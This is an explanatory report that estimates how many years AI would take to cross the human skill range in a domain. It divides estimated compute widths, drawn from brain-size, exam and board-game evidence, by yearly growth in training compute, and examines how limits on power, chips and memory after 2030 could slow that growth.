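# How Long AI Would Take to Cross the Human Skill Range if Compute Growth Slows After 2030

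## Human skill range, training compute and the crossing-time formula

AI systems usually match an ordinary person at an activity before they match the best specialists. One way to estimate the years between the two uses training compute, since developers improve models in large part by training them with more of it. The estimate divides the extra compute needed to go from average to expert performance by the annual growth in training compute, with both measured in orders of magnitude. Since 2020, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about four- to five-fold a year. Limits on electricity, chips, capital and data may cut that to about two-fold after 2030, which would lengthen the estimated gap.

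ImageNet, a large collection of pictures labeled with nouns, gives one example of how long AI takes to cross the human skill range. A person or program gets five guesses at each picture's label and succeeds if one is right. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), programs took more than 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person and another three to reach that of a trained one. For programming, law or mathematical research, it would be useful to predict when AI will reach the trained level.

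The *human range* in a domain is the span of skill from an average person to the best experts, and the *crossing time* is the number of calendar years AI takes to get from one end to the other. Estimates differ in what they mean by "average". *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, from the nonprofit institute Epoch AI, describes a similar ambiguity in a common definition of artificial general intelligence, software that can do or learn "everything that a human can do", which could mean surpassing the median human, some upper decile or everybody. AI Impacts starts its ImageNet range from a person who has not practiced the task. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, a speculative essay from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, starts from the median member of a profession. The best person in a field of two million is then about five standard deviations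 above the start, while the few best researchers at an AI company are only about three above its median employee. *How many OOMs of compute span the human range?*, by the pseudonymous forum writer tickybob (2025), goes from the median human to the most gifted of ten billion, a span of 6.5 standard deviations. Two estimates can differ by a factor of two simply because they start in different places, so an estimate is of little use unless it defines "average".

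### Skill on a scale of compute

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-3 took 3×10²³ FLOP in 2020 and its GPT-4 took 2×10²⁵ in 2023. Numbers this large are easier to handle in *orders of magnitude* (OOMs), or factors of ten. GPT-4 took about 67 times as much compute as GPT-3, or 1.8 OOMs more.

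*Compute width* puts the human range on the same scale. It is the number of OOMs of training compute that separate an average-level model from an expert-level one when both use the same algorithms. (tickybob, reasoning from brain sizes, gets about 1.5 OOMs, and other methods give other answers.)

The condition about algorithms matters because models from different years use different algorithms. GPT-5 outperforms GPT-4.5 on a range of benchmarks, although OpenAI probably trained it with less compute. Improvements that reach the same performance with less training compute are called *algorithmic progress*. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence, estimates its pace at roughly two- to six-fold a year.

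*Effective compute* is training compute (C) multiplied by a factor for the quality of the algorithms (A). *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) treats performance as a function of this product. A model trained with ten times the FLOP of an older one, using algorithms 3.5 times as efficient, has 35 times the effective compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimate that algorithms become 3.5 times as efficient each year. If training compute also grows 4.5-fold a year, effective compute rises about 16-fold a year, close to the 15-fold (1.2 OOMs) that Redwood Research assumes. The agreement is reassuring, though both figures probably draw on the same earlier work at Epoch AI.

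### The formula

Suppose the compute of the largest training runs grows by a factor *g* every year. After *T* years it has grown by *g* multiplied by itself *T* times. The crossing is complete when this growth equals the compute width *W*, that is, when $g^T = 10^W$. Taking logarithms gives

$$T = \frac{W}{\log_{10} g}$$

or, in words, crossing time equals compute width divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. The denominator is just the growth rate in OOMs a year.

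| Yearly growth of compute | OOMs a year | Doubling time | Years to cover one OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 0.70 | 5.2 months | 1.4 |
| 4× | 0.60 | 6.0 months | 1.7 |
| 3× | 0.48 | 7.6 months | 2.1 |
| 2.5× | 0.40 | 9.1 months | 2.5 |
| 2× | 0.30 | 12 months | 3.3 |

A given compute width takes 2.0 to 2.3 times as long to cross if training compute grows two-fold each year instead of four- to five-fold. This ratio, the *stretch factor*, does not depend on the width. Four-fold growth is two doublings a year, five-fold growth is about 2.3, and two-fold growth is one. People who disagree about the width of the human range can therefore agree about the stretch factor, but they will still disagree about how long the crossing takes. A stretch factor of 2.3 turns six months into about 14 months, and four years into about nine years.

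The ratio applies in full only to a crossing that begins after the slowdown. If AI matched the average person in some domain at the start of 2028 and compute kept growing five-fold a year until 2030, the first 1.4 OOMs of the crossing would happen at the old rate, and only the remainder, if any, would take longer.

The formula also omits yearly algorithmic progress, which would add a second term to the denominator. If that term stayed the same while compute growth slowed, the stretch factor would fall below two. Whitfill and colleagues assume instead that better algorithms come from experiments that themselves use compute, so the two terms shrink in proportion. Every crossing is then shorter than the formula gives, but the stretch factor is unchanged.

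### Where the four- to five-fold trend comes from

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated how fast training compute had grown, using models in its database released up to May of that year. The rate depended on which models it counted. Compute for notable models (those highly cited, record-setting or widely used) had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. For models that ranked among the ten largest at their release, it had grown 5.3-fold a year overall, but 4.2-fold a year after about 2018. Compute for the ten largest language models grew much faster until about mid-2020, when they caught up with the rest of the field, and then grew about five-fold a year (90% confidence interval 3.1 to 7.3). Epoch recommended "4-5x/year" as the summary.

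Epoch's tentative explanation for the 2018 break is that researchers before then ran small experiments on hardware that could have supported much larger ones, so they could scale up easily, but growth slowed once training runs passed about 10²² FLOP and needed big dedicated clusters. If so, growth in frontier training compute has already slowed once for a physical reason.

The rate since 2018 also depends on excluding AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems that spent most of their compute on simulated games. Including them lowers the rate to 3.3-fold, which would make the stretch factor about 1.7. Epoch's reason for excluding them is sensible, since neither system resembles the models that people now want to forecast, but the difference shows how much two data points can change the estimated rate.

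As a check, Epoch extrapolated from GPT-3 to the date of GPT-4. Four-fold annual growth gives 1×10²⁵ FLOP and five-fold gives 3×10²⁵, on either side of Epoch's estimate of 2×10²⁵ for GPT-4. The data used to estimate the two rates already included GPT-4, which weakens the check. Epoch also reports that using only models older than GPT-3 would have given annual growth anywhere from 3.2-fold to 6.9-fold.

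Training compute has grown because developers have used more chips, faster chips and longer runs. In a breakdown of frontier models since 2018, Epoch AI found that the number of chips in a training run rose 1.69-fold a year, the length of the run 1.53-fold and the speed of the chips 1.41-fold. These multiply to about 3.6-fold a year, less than the 4.2-fold that Epoch measures directly, because Epoch does not know all three quantities for every model. For the models where it does, the product rises 4.3-fold a year. In logarithms, the extra chips account for about 40% of the growth, the longer runs for a third and the faster chips for the rest. Runs cannot keep lengthening by half every year. If they stopped lengthening, developers increased the number of chips 1.4-fold a year instead of 1.7-fold, and chip speed kept improving at the same rate, compute would grow about two-fold a year.

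### How well anyone can see the trend in 2026

Epoch AI has not lowered its estimate of growth in training compute. The November 2026 edition of its *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown five-fold (0.7 OOMs) a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total among the top five. Elsewhere, Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of four- to six-fold for the annual figure.

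Yet the largest training run it could name in September 2026 was still Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 and trained with about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. Training compute grew 4.3-fold a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4, well within the range. If no larger run had taken place by September 2026, the average growth since GPT-3 would be only 3.2-fold a year.

Secrecy probably explains most of that difference. Developers do not publish the training compute of their closed 2026 models, and Epoch AI explains in its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP that developers of several older models also disclosed too little for a direct estimate. Epoch considers its "Confident" estimates accurate within a factor of three, its "Likely" ones within ten and its "Speculative" ones within thirty. A thirty-fold error is 1.5 OOMs, as much as tickybob's whole human range. Errors affect the slope of a long trend less than they affect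 any single point. For example, a three-fold error at the end of a six-year series changes five-fold annual growth to about 4.2-fold or six-fold.

A harder problem is that the largest models have not always been the best. OpenAI had made each whole-numbered GPT about 100 times larger than the last, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue this pattern. Instead, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to changes in post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model that has already learned from a vast body of text. Until 2024, post-training typically used about a hundredth as much compute as initial training. Researchers then found ways to teach models to reason at length, and a little extra post-training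 could replace roughly nine-tenths of the initial training compute at equal performance. Under pressure from competitors, OpenAI applied the new methods to a smaller model instead of waiting until it could apply them to a large one.

According to the same analysis, most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, whereas five-fold annual growth would have meant 56 times as much. By this measure, the compute of the best models grew at most about 1.6-fold a year, slower than in the two-fold scenario, while their skill kept rising quickly. Using 5× in the crossing-time formula for those years would therefore combine the compute growth of one set of models with the skill gains of another.

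Epoch regards the episode as temporary. Post-training grew so fast that it would soon take up a large part of the total budget, and further gains would then need bigger budgets again. Epoch therefore expected a return to the old trend, "though perhaps not for long". It also concedes that "training compute" is becoming hard to define. The term covers the final training run but not the experiments before it, and if a large model generates the training data for a small one, it is unclear whether the large model's compute belongs in the small one's total.

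Spending and construction are easier to observe. According to the November 2026 listing of Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic's compute spending is growing four-fold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while OpenAI's is growing three-fold. The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. Since a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much chip performance each year, three- to four-fold growth in spending means 4.5- to six-fold growth in compute. That is consistent with the trend, though the companies also use this compute to serve customers and run experiments. The world's supply of new AI chips is growing more slowly, at 2.5-fold a year, so the leading companies can outpace it only by taking a larger share. They have room to do so for a while, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI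 used 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025.

Most forecasts extend the trend to about 2030 and are vague or pessimistic about later years. In a white paper with the power-industry institute EPRI, Epoch AI expected compute to keep growing four- to five-fold a year until 2030 and called compute scaling the main uncertainty after that. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) has a median scenario of 4.6-fold growth a year until 2030, after which investment in the largest run grows by only 20% a year. If chip performance per dollar improves 1.5-fold a year, compute would then grow about 1.8-fold a year, assuming the length of runs doesn't change. Whitfill and colleagues converted OpenAI's projections of its own compute spending into FLOP, and growth in those projections slows earlier, from about 2028.

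Bengio and colleagues come closest to giving an official view. They consider exponential growth in compute technically feasible until around 2030, and calculate that five-fold annual growth until then would allow training runs with roughly 3,000 times the compute of today's, or 3.5 OOMs. They don't predict that this growth will happen. The largest runs already cost about $500 million in compute, the next generation may cost $1 billion to $10 billion, and companies may sharply cut their investment if revenue disappoints. They also present four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organization, and treat all four as plausible. In one, lower returns to investors and shortages of hardware and energy slow the growth of compute before the end of the decade.

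## Estimates of the compute gap between an average person and a top expert

Compute width is much less certain than the other input to the crossing-time formula. The most direct way to measure it would be to train a series of models with the same algorithms and increasing amounts of compute, then see where each one ranks among people. The available estimates are less direct and rely on human brain sizes, exam results and board games. The main ones range from 1.5 to a little over 4 OOMs.

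The estimates also depend on how wide the human range is, which has long been disputed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, has argued that the "village idiot" and Einstein are very close together on the scale of possible minds. The usual argument is that human brains are nearly identical to one another when compared with other animals' brains, so it should take little engineering effort to get from a mediocre mind to a brilliant one. *The range of human intelligence*, by AI Impacts, gathers evidence that the range is wide. The physicist William Shockley found in 1957 that the top researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored nothing while somebody scored 100. These people had already chosen the field, so the gap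 between the best of them and the general public is presumably wider still, though AI Impacts concedes that practice may explain much of it.

Neither side's evidence is easy to convert into compute. AI Impacts points out that every generation introduces harmful mutations, so people would differ in ability however hard it is to build a better brain. Similarly, breaking a random part often makes a machine worse, but an engineer learns little from this about how to improve a working machine. This is a reason to distrust any estimate of the compute gap based on comparing human brains, including the narrowest of the main estimates.

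### Brain size

tickybob's figure of about 1.5 OOMs starts from the number of neurons in the cortex. This number varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 to 17%, depending on the source, and tickybob takes 17%. Differences in brain volume, a reasonable stand-in for neuron count, explain between 5 and 15% of the variance in intelligence test scores, and tickybob takes 5%. Variance is the square of the standard deviation. If neurons explain a twentieth of the variance, their standard deviation would have to be √20, or 4.47, times larger to explain all of it. That turns 17% into 76%.

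Over tickybob's span of 6.5 standard deviations, the ratio of the ablest person's "effective neuron count" to the median person's is then

$$1 + 6.5 \times \frac{0.17}{\sqrt{0.05}} \approx 5.9$$

tickybob treats neurons as if they were parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. A language model with six times the parameters learns best from about six times the data, so training it takes about 36 times the compute, or roughly 1.5 OOMs. tickybob calls this a toy model and says that the last step is "probably wrong" as a description of brains.

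The conclusion is somewhat sensitive to the choice of 5%, though tickybob says it is not. With 15% instead, the width falls to 1.2 OOMs, and if the standard deviation of neuron counts is 10% rather than tickybob's 17%, it falls to 0.9.

The shape of the ability distribution matters more. A commenter on the post, niplav, asked whether the many factors behind intelligence add up or multiply. If they add up, a strong factor can make up for a weak one, and ability is normally distributed. If they multiply, one very low factor ruins the whole, and ability is log-normal, with a long upper tail. tickybob answered that intelligence test scores are close to normal, but Mo Putera replied that test publishers rescale the raw results to produce a normal curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The normal shape of IQ scores therefore can't settle the question.

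With a standard deviation of 76% of the mean, a normal curve implies that everyone more than 1.3 standard deviations below average, about 9% of people, has fewer than zero effective neurons. A log-normal distribution with the same relative spread avoids this problem, but puts the top person at about 80 times the median instead of six times. Squaring 80 gives a width of 3.8 OOMs, two and a half times tickybob's estimate.

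The squaring step, by contrast, widens the estimate. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, used the same step in a larger model of how quickly AI could automate work. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer objected that nobody has shown that people with bigger brains learn from more data, and said they just get more out of the same childhood. Without the squaring, the estimated width halves to about 0.8 OOMs on tickybob's other assumptions.

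Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* estimates that a 10% larger brain brings about 4.5 more IQ points, so a tenfold larger one, which is 24 successive increases of 10%, would bring about 110. If training compute grows with the square of brain size, that is 55 points, or 3.7 standard deviations, for each OOM of training compute. tickybob's numbers imply 4.2. Redwood Research gets about three with squaring and six without, and puts the plausible range at two to six. The rough agreement is less impressive than it looks, because all three calculations depend on the same weak correlation between brain volume and test scores. Redwood Research also notes that this correlation may overstate the effect of size, since aging shrinks brains and lowers scores for separate reasons, and harmful mutations may do both. If so, the compute gap is larger.

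### Exams and contests

Redwood Research puts little weight on evidence from brains and more on how AI models have improved. It estimates that each tenfold increase in effective compute moves an AI up by about 1.2 standard deviations (SD) within a profession. If algorithms are fixed, this means a tenfold increase in training compute. The estimate is rough, and Redwood Research describes its view as "maybe a bit above 1 SD with huge error bars".

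The best evidence compares GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams that people also take. Redwood Research converted each model's percentile into standard deviations from the average test-taker and took the difference. GPT-4 was ahead by 0.5 on the SAT for college admission, 1.2 on the LSAT for law school, 1.4 on the verbal section of the GRE for graduate school, and 1.9 on Advanced Placement calculus. GPT-4 also had 1 to 1.5 OOMs more effective compute than GPT-3.5. A typical gain of one standard deviation therefore implies 0.7 to 1.0 standard deviations per OOM, slightly below the figure Redwood Research adopts, while the individual exams give a range of 0.3 to 1.9. People who take an entrance exam also differ from those who practice the profession, so a gain of one standard deviation among law-school applicants may not be the same size among lawyers. Redwood Research acknowledges mixing the two groups.

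The second comparison uses o1-preview, o1 and o3, OpenAI models trained to reason at length. Each model was about one standard deviation better than the one before on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, and on the AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times the compute of o1, and Redwood Research considers a similar factor plausible for the earlier step. That fits one standard deviation per OOM, but Redwood Research is counting the compute used for reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practices on problems and learns from its successes. As long as this stage takes a small share of the budget, a tenfold increase in it adds far less than an OOM to total training compute. The human range, measured in OOMs of total training compute, may therefore have been narrower for these models than the contest results suggest.

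Redwood Research's two skill gaps can be converted to compute at 1.2 standard deviations per order of magnitude (OOM). An AI company's median employee is 1.5 standard deviations above the median of the wider field and its few best researchers are 4.5 above, so the gap between them is 3 standard deviations, or 2.5 OOMs. The gap between the median member of a profession of two million and its best member is 5 standard deviations, or 4.2 OOMs.

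In Redwood Research's scheme, the same OOM also gives three times as many copies of the AI, each running 1.25 times as fast. A developer who wanted only skill could presumably give up the extra copies and speed for more of it, which would shrink the widths. But the extra copies and speed reflect a judgment about how developers would use better algorithms, and the exam evidence shows no similar gains. At release, OpenAI charged about 20 times as much per token (a short piece of text) for GPT-4 as for GPT-3.5, so GPT-4's higher scores came with fewer copies for a given budget.

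Redwood Research also offers an alternative estimate based on rank, in which each OOM improves an AI's rank among professionals 20-fold, for example from 2,000th best to 100th. Moving from the median of two million people to first place is a million-fold improvement, which takes 4.6 OOMs. Moving from the company's median employee to its best few, roughly from rank 130,000 to rank 7, takes 3.3 OOMs.

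| Stretch of the range, in a profession of two million | Standard-deviation model | Rank-order model |
|---|---|---|
| Median to 1 SD above (rank 1,000,000 to about 300,000) | 0.8 OOMs | 0.4 OOMs |
| 4 SD above to the best (rank 63 to 1) | 0.8 OOMs | 1.4 OOMs |
| Company median to its best few | 2.5 OOMs | 3.3 OOMs |
| Median to the best | 4.2 OOMs | 4.6 OOMs |

In the rank model, the early part of the human range takes little compute and the last part takes a lot, because very few people are left to overtake near the top and each step up in rank needs a bigger gain in skill. Redwood Research prefers the standard-deviation model overall, mainly because the rank model seems to predict progress that is too slow for AIs that have already passed every human. Near the top of the human range, though, it expects the rank model to be more accurate and the standard-deviation model to predict progress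 that is too fast. That part of the range matters most for a crossing, so the estimates of 2.5 and 4.2 are probably a little low on Redwood Research's own view.

### Board games

Unlike exams, games have a scale of skill that researchers can plot directly against compute. Chess uses Elo ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of a match. A player with a 400-point lead should score ten points for every one the weaker player scores.

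In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 models with AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns by playing against itself. The models played Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Once a model had enough compute to beat random play, its best achievable rating rose by about 500 Elo per OOM of training compute until it reached perfect play. This slope was the same on every board size, a result that *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) also reports in its summary of the field. Each step up in board size added about 500 Elo between random and perfect play, so larger boards took more OOMs of compute to cover the full range.

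Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, repeated the exercise with Connect Four and Pentago. In their power law, playing strength grows as compute raised to an exponent α. Elo is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of strength, so each OOM of compute adds 400α points. Their exponent was 0.55 in both games, or 220 Elo per OOM. The same formula applied to Jones's Hex data gives an exponent of about 1.3, or 520 Elo per OOM. Neumann and Gros don't know why the exponents differ so much. The cause may be the games, or that Jones made his networks both deeper and wider while they only made theirs wider.

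AI Impacts puts the human range in chess at about 2,000 points, from 800 for a beginner to 2,800 for a world champion. Crossing that range would take 4 OOMs of training compute if chess followed the Hex slope and 9 if it followed the Connect Four slope. Chess may follow neither, since the networks in these studies were tiny. Jones's largest runs used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, roughly one three-millionth of the compute used to train GPT-3.

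Evidence from Go suggests a much narrower range. Davidson estimates that the best player in the world is 2,800 Elo above an intermediate amateur. He also estimates from AlphaGo Zero's published results that each doubling of training compute added 300 to 700 Elo. This implies a human range of four to nine doublings, or 1 to 3 OOMs. The gap is half as large, 0.5 to 1.5 OOMs, if the starting point is slightly below professional level.

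The rate for Go is at least twice the rate for Hex, and part of the difference may come from how analysts estimated the Go rate. Redwood Research made a similar estimate from one AlphaGo Zero run, in which the program went from about the level of the thousandth-best human at hour 15 to better than any human at hour 40. That is a gain of 1.9 standard deviations for less than three times the compute, or about 4 standard deviations per OOM. Redwood Research discounts this figure because a program partway through a long run is not the best program that could be trained with that much compute, so the comparison makes progress look too fast. A proper comparison would use separate runs, each with a network of the right size, as Jones, and separately Neumann and Gros, did for their smaller games.

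The width of the human range also depends on how much compute the program uses during play. Jones found that a program with 10 times more training compute could reach the same strength with about 15 times less compute during play. A program that searches more therefore enters and leaves the human range at a lower level of training compute, so an estimate of the width should hold the amount of search fixed. Redwood Research guesses that without any search during play, AlphaGo Zero would have gained only about one standard deviation per OOM, close to the rate it infers from language models.

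How wide a skill gap looks also depends on the units. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) observe in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that in a game without draws, a player's strength can rise without limit while the win rate stops at 100%. A good player and a champion both beat a weak opponent nearly every time, so their win rates barely differ. Benchmark scores also flatten as they approach 100%. Error rates show the gap more clearly. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving the error rate takes about 90 times the training compute, or 2 OOMs, under a standard scaling law for language models. By that measure, an expert who makes a quarter as many mistakes as an average person is almost 4 OOMs away. The calculation treats each token as an independent chance to fail, which is not true of real tasks, so it is better evidence that the gap can be large than of its exact size.

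### Davidson's effective FLOP gap

Davidson's best-known figure is an "effective FLOP gap" of about 4 OOMs, with anything from 1 to 8 plausible. The gap runs from AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can readily perform all of them. He weights each task by how much people earned from doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that organizations could profitably adapt their work to the AI within a year if they made it a priority. People may easily mistake this gap for a compute width because he divides it by the growth of effective compute to get a number of years, just as the crossing-time formula does.

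Most of that distance comes from some tasks being harder for AI than others. Davidson uses an extrapolation of language models' scores in which the first benchmark passes 90% with about 4 OOMs less training compute than the last. He also compares AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, with GPT-1. The two networks were of similar size, but AlphaStar took about 2×10²³ FLOP to train and GPT-1 about 10¹⁹. If some jobs need training like AlphaStar's and others only training like GPT-1's, AI will reach the human range in them at very different times, even if it crosses that range quickly in each.

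Davidson also counted evidence from single domains, including the Go estimate and the brain-size calculation, but warned that it understates the gap. His reviewer thought he should drop most of it. AI has already passed the best humans in some domains and barely started in others, so the range of skill within one domain is a poor guide to the distance between domains. Only the very best Go players earn a living, so the full range of skill in Go is much wider than the range anyone pays for, which can lead to an overestimate. A single game also leaves out the differences in difficulty between kinds of work, which can lead to an underestimate. The reviewer added that several of Davidson's figures are lower bounds and that averaging them makes no sense. If one line of evidence implies at least 2 OOMs and another at least 4, the gap is at least 4.

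Conversely, a gap between tasks is not an estimate of the human range within a task, and Davidson's 4 OOMs is close to the 4.2 from Redwood Research's rate only by coincidence. Davidson's gap is the one to use for estimating how long AI will take to go from useful to able to do every job. His Go estimate of 1 to 3 OOMs is more relevant to how long AI will take to go from average to expert in one profession.

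### Three widths for the calculation

Three widths cover most of the disagreement.

| Compute width | Factor of compute | Lower end | Upper end | Source | Other readings of the same evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 OOMs | about 30 | Median human | Ablest of ten billion | tickybob | 0.8 without squaring, 3.8 if log-normal |
| 2.5 OOMs | about 300 | Median researcher at an AI company | The company's few best | Redwood Research | 3.3 by rank |
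| 4.2 OOMs | about 15,000 | Median of a profession of two million | Its best member | Redwood Research | 4.6 by rank |

The smallest estimate, tickybob's 1.5 OOMs, covers the widest range of people, at 6.5 standard deviations. At Redwood Research's rate, that range would take 5.4 OOMs. The estimates of 2.5 and 4.2 OOMs differ only in who counts as average and who counts as expert, whereas the 1.5 estimate assumes that the same increase in compute adds more ability. Redwood Research's rate deserves more weight because it comes mainly from AI models that improved as developers gave them more compute, and because the Hex results fit a wide range better than a narrow one. The 1.5 estimate is still useful as a low case, particularly as the Go estimates fall on both sides of it.

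## Limits from electricity, chip supply and training-run length

The growth rate in the crossing-time formula has physical limits. To get more compute for a training run, a developer has to find more electricity, get more computation from each watt, or train for longer, and the yearly growth factors multiply:

$$g_{\text{compute}} = g_{\text{power}} \times g_{\text{computation per watt}} \times g_{\text{run length}}$$

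*Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by EPRI and Epoch AI, assumes that computation per watt will improve by 33 to 52% a year. If training runs stop getting longer, doubling compute every year would require 1.3 to 1.5 times as much power each year, and quadrupling it would require 2.6 to 3 times as much. Chip production also limits compute growth.

### Electricity

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run of 2030 would need 6 gigawatts (GW) of power. It started from Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model trained with 4×10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Including cooling, networking and other equipment, the cluster needed 1,700 watts per chip, or 27 megawatts (MW) in total. If the trend continued, the largest run of 2030 would use 2×10²⁹ FLOP, 5,000 times as much as Llama. But Epoch expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, simpler 8-bit arithmetic to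 double that, and runs to last three times as long, which spreads the energy over more days. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's.

Epoch then estimated that a single campus could probably have 1 to 5 GW by 2030, and that a company that linked its data centers across the United States could have more. It assumed that the capacity of all American data centers would grow 15% a year, from 40 to 90 GW, and that ordinary computing would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The company with the largest share might hold a third of the 30 GW and use 80% of that, or 8 GW, for one training run. To allow for errors in the growth rates, Epoch gave a range of 2 to 45 GW, enough for runs of 2×10²⁸ to 2×10³⁰ FLOP.

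To get from Grok 4's level in July 2025 to Epoch's ceilings by mid-2030, compute would have to grow 2.1-fold a year at the low end and 5.3-fold at the high end. Epoch's overall conclusion that runs of about 2×10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible corresponds to 3.3-fold a year. Electricity could therefore hold growth below the trend of four- to five-fold a year even before 2030, and Epoch expected it to be the first limit developers would hit.

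Its assumption of 30 GW for American AI now looks too low. EPRI expects more than 50 GW by 2030, up from 5 GW in 2025. In an early 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel estimated that the United States would add about 20 GW that year. Patel founded SemiAnalysis, a research firm that collects and sells data on data centers and chip factories.

Epoch AI and EPRI forecast that the largest training run of 2030 will draw 4 to 16 GW, assuming that the power needed for the largest run grows 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year. They estimate demand by dividing the trend in compute by expected gains in efficiency and run length, and do not check whether that much power could be supplied. Epoch says that growth on this scale may not be feasible, especially at the upper end.

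Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis as the largest AI data center in operation, with a power capacity of about 946 MW in September 2026. Reaching 4 to 16 GW by the end of 2030 would require growth of 1.4- to 1.9-fold a year. That is slower than the recent pace, as the capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year. But Epoch AI cautions that a site does not always run at full capacity, and that its owner may not use all of it for one training run.

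Announced sites also suggest that the record for computing capacity will grow more slowly than its recent 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI's list of sites under construction goes from Colossus 2, with the equivalent of 1.1 million H100 chips in July 2026, to Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million in January 2028, an increase of 2.2-fold a year. The list may still be missing some sites that will matter in 2028, because builders can go from empty land to a working data center in under two years.

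Companies that can't get enough power from the grid can generate their own or buy it directly from a power plant. Colossus 2's predecessor ran partly on gas generators in 2025 while it waited for more grid power. Amazon signed a contract for up to 960 MW from a nuclear plant next to its Pennsylvania campus, though two utilities challenged the deal because they thought it avoided shared grid costs. Few existing plants can support larger deals. Epoch counted 27 in the United States with more than 2.5 GW of capacity, and long-term contracts already commit much of their output. Epoch also estimated that by 2030 the equipment to power a training run would cost about 40% as much as the chips, and that developers could add gas or solar capacity within three to five years of deciding to. Patel expects power to stop being the main bottleneck within a couple of years. Google has already paid deposits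 on gas turbines for 2028 and 2029.

Developers can also split a run between sites. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters, and Google did the same with Gemini 2.5 Pro. EPRI notes that developers have kept training synchronized between data centers 15 to 50 miles apart. The sites need very fast links because they must keep exchanging updates to the model. But Epoch calculated that if links keep improving on the current trend, they would support runs of 3×10²⁹ to 2×10³¹ FLOP, and power would run short before bandwidth.

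Moving data between chips may be a worse problem than moving it between sites. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* reports an estimate that, with present technology and a three-month limit, training runs above 2×10²⁸ FLOP become inefficient because the chips spend more time moving data than calculating. That is only 40 times the compute used to train Grok 4, and developers would reach it in late 2027 if training compute grew five-fold a year from July 2025. Epoch's 2024 analysis put a related limit, the delay as signals pass through a large model whose steps must happen in order, far higher, at 3×10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP. The two estimates assume different run lengths and networks, and better networks would raise both.

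After 2030, how fast training compute can grow on the available electricity depends on whether AI can keep taking a larger share of the supply. In 2024, Epoch put growth in total American data-center capacity at 10 to 30% a year. At that rate, a company with a fixed share of capacity and training runs of fixed length could increase its training compute 1.5- to 2.0-fold a year. If AI capacity instead grew 47% a year, as in Epoch's central projection to 2030, the increase would be 2.0- to 2.2-fold a year.

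Electricity would be much harder to supply if the old trend continued. If a training run drew 4 GW in 2030 and power demand kept growing 2.2-fold a year, a run in 2035 would draw about 200 GW. All American power plants produced an average of 477 GW in 2023. If compute instead grew two-fold a year, the 2035 run would draw 16 to 30 GW.

### Packaging and memory

An AI chip combines a logic die, which does the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which hold the model and feed it to the die. Manufacturers join them in a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies packaging and HBM, rather than logic dies, as the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025.

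Packaging is easier to expand than memory, according to Patel, because it is much simpler than making the silicon. HBM consists of ordinary memory chips (DRAM) stacked for speed, and each bit of it takes up three to four times as much silicon wafer as a bit of ordinary DRAM. Chip designers can't easily go back to ordinary DRAM because the processor would spend most of its time waiting for data. A stack of the latest HBM moves about 2.5 terabytes a second across roughly a centimeter of the chip's edge, compared with 0.06 to 0.13 for ordinary memory along the same edge.

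Patel says the shortage arose because memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building factories. Prices did not rise sharply until 2025, and a memory factory takes two years to build, so he expects no significant new capacity before late 2027 or 2028. Micron has bought a factory from a Taiwanese maker of older chips, and SK Hynix and Samsung are trying to increase output at their existing sites. AI companies are outbidding phone and computer makers for memory. Patel projected that smartphone sales would fall from 1.1 billion a year to about 800 million in 2026 and to 500 or 600 million in 2027.

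Memory can be diverted from phones only once, but doing so eases the shortage until the new factories open. Recent shipments also look better than they would in a severe shortage. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power shipped by Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, doubled from the second quarter of 2026 to the third. This is weak evidence about the whole market, since it covers one quarter from one supplier that was switching to a more powerful chip. Even so, memory looks like more of a limit up to 2028 than in the 2030s, except that memory factories need the same scarce machine as logic-die factories.

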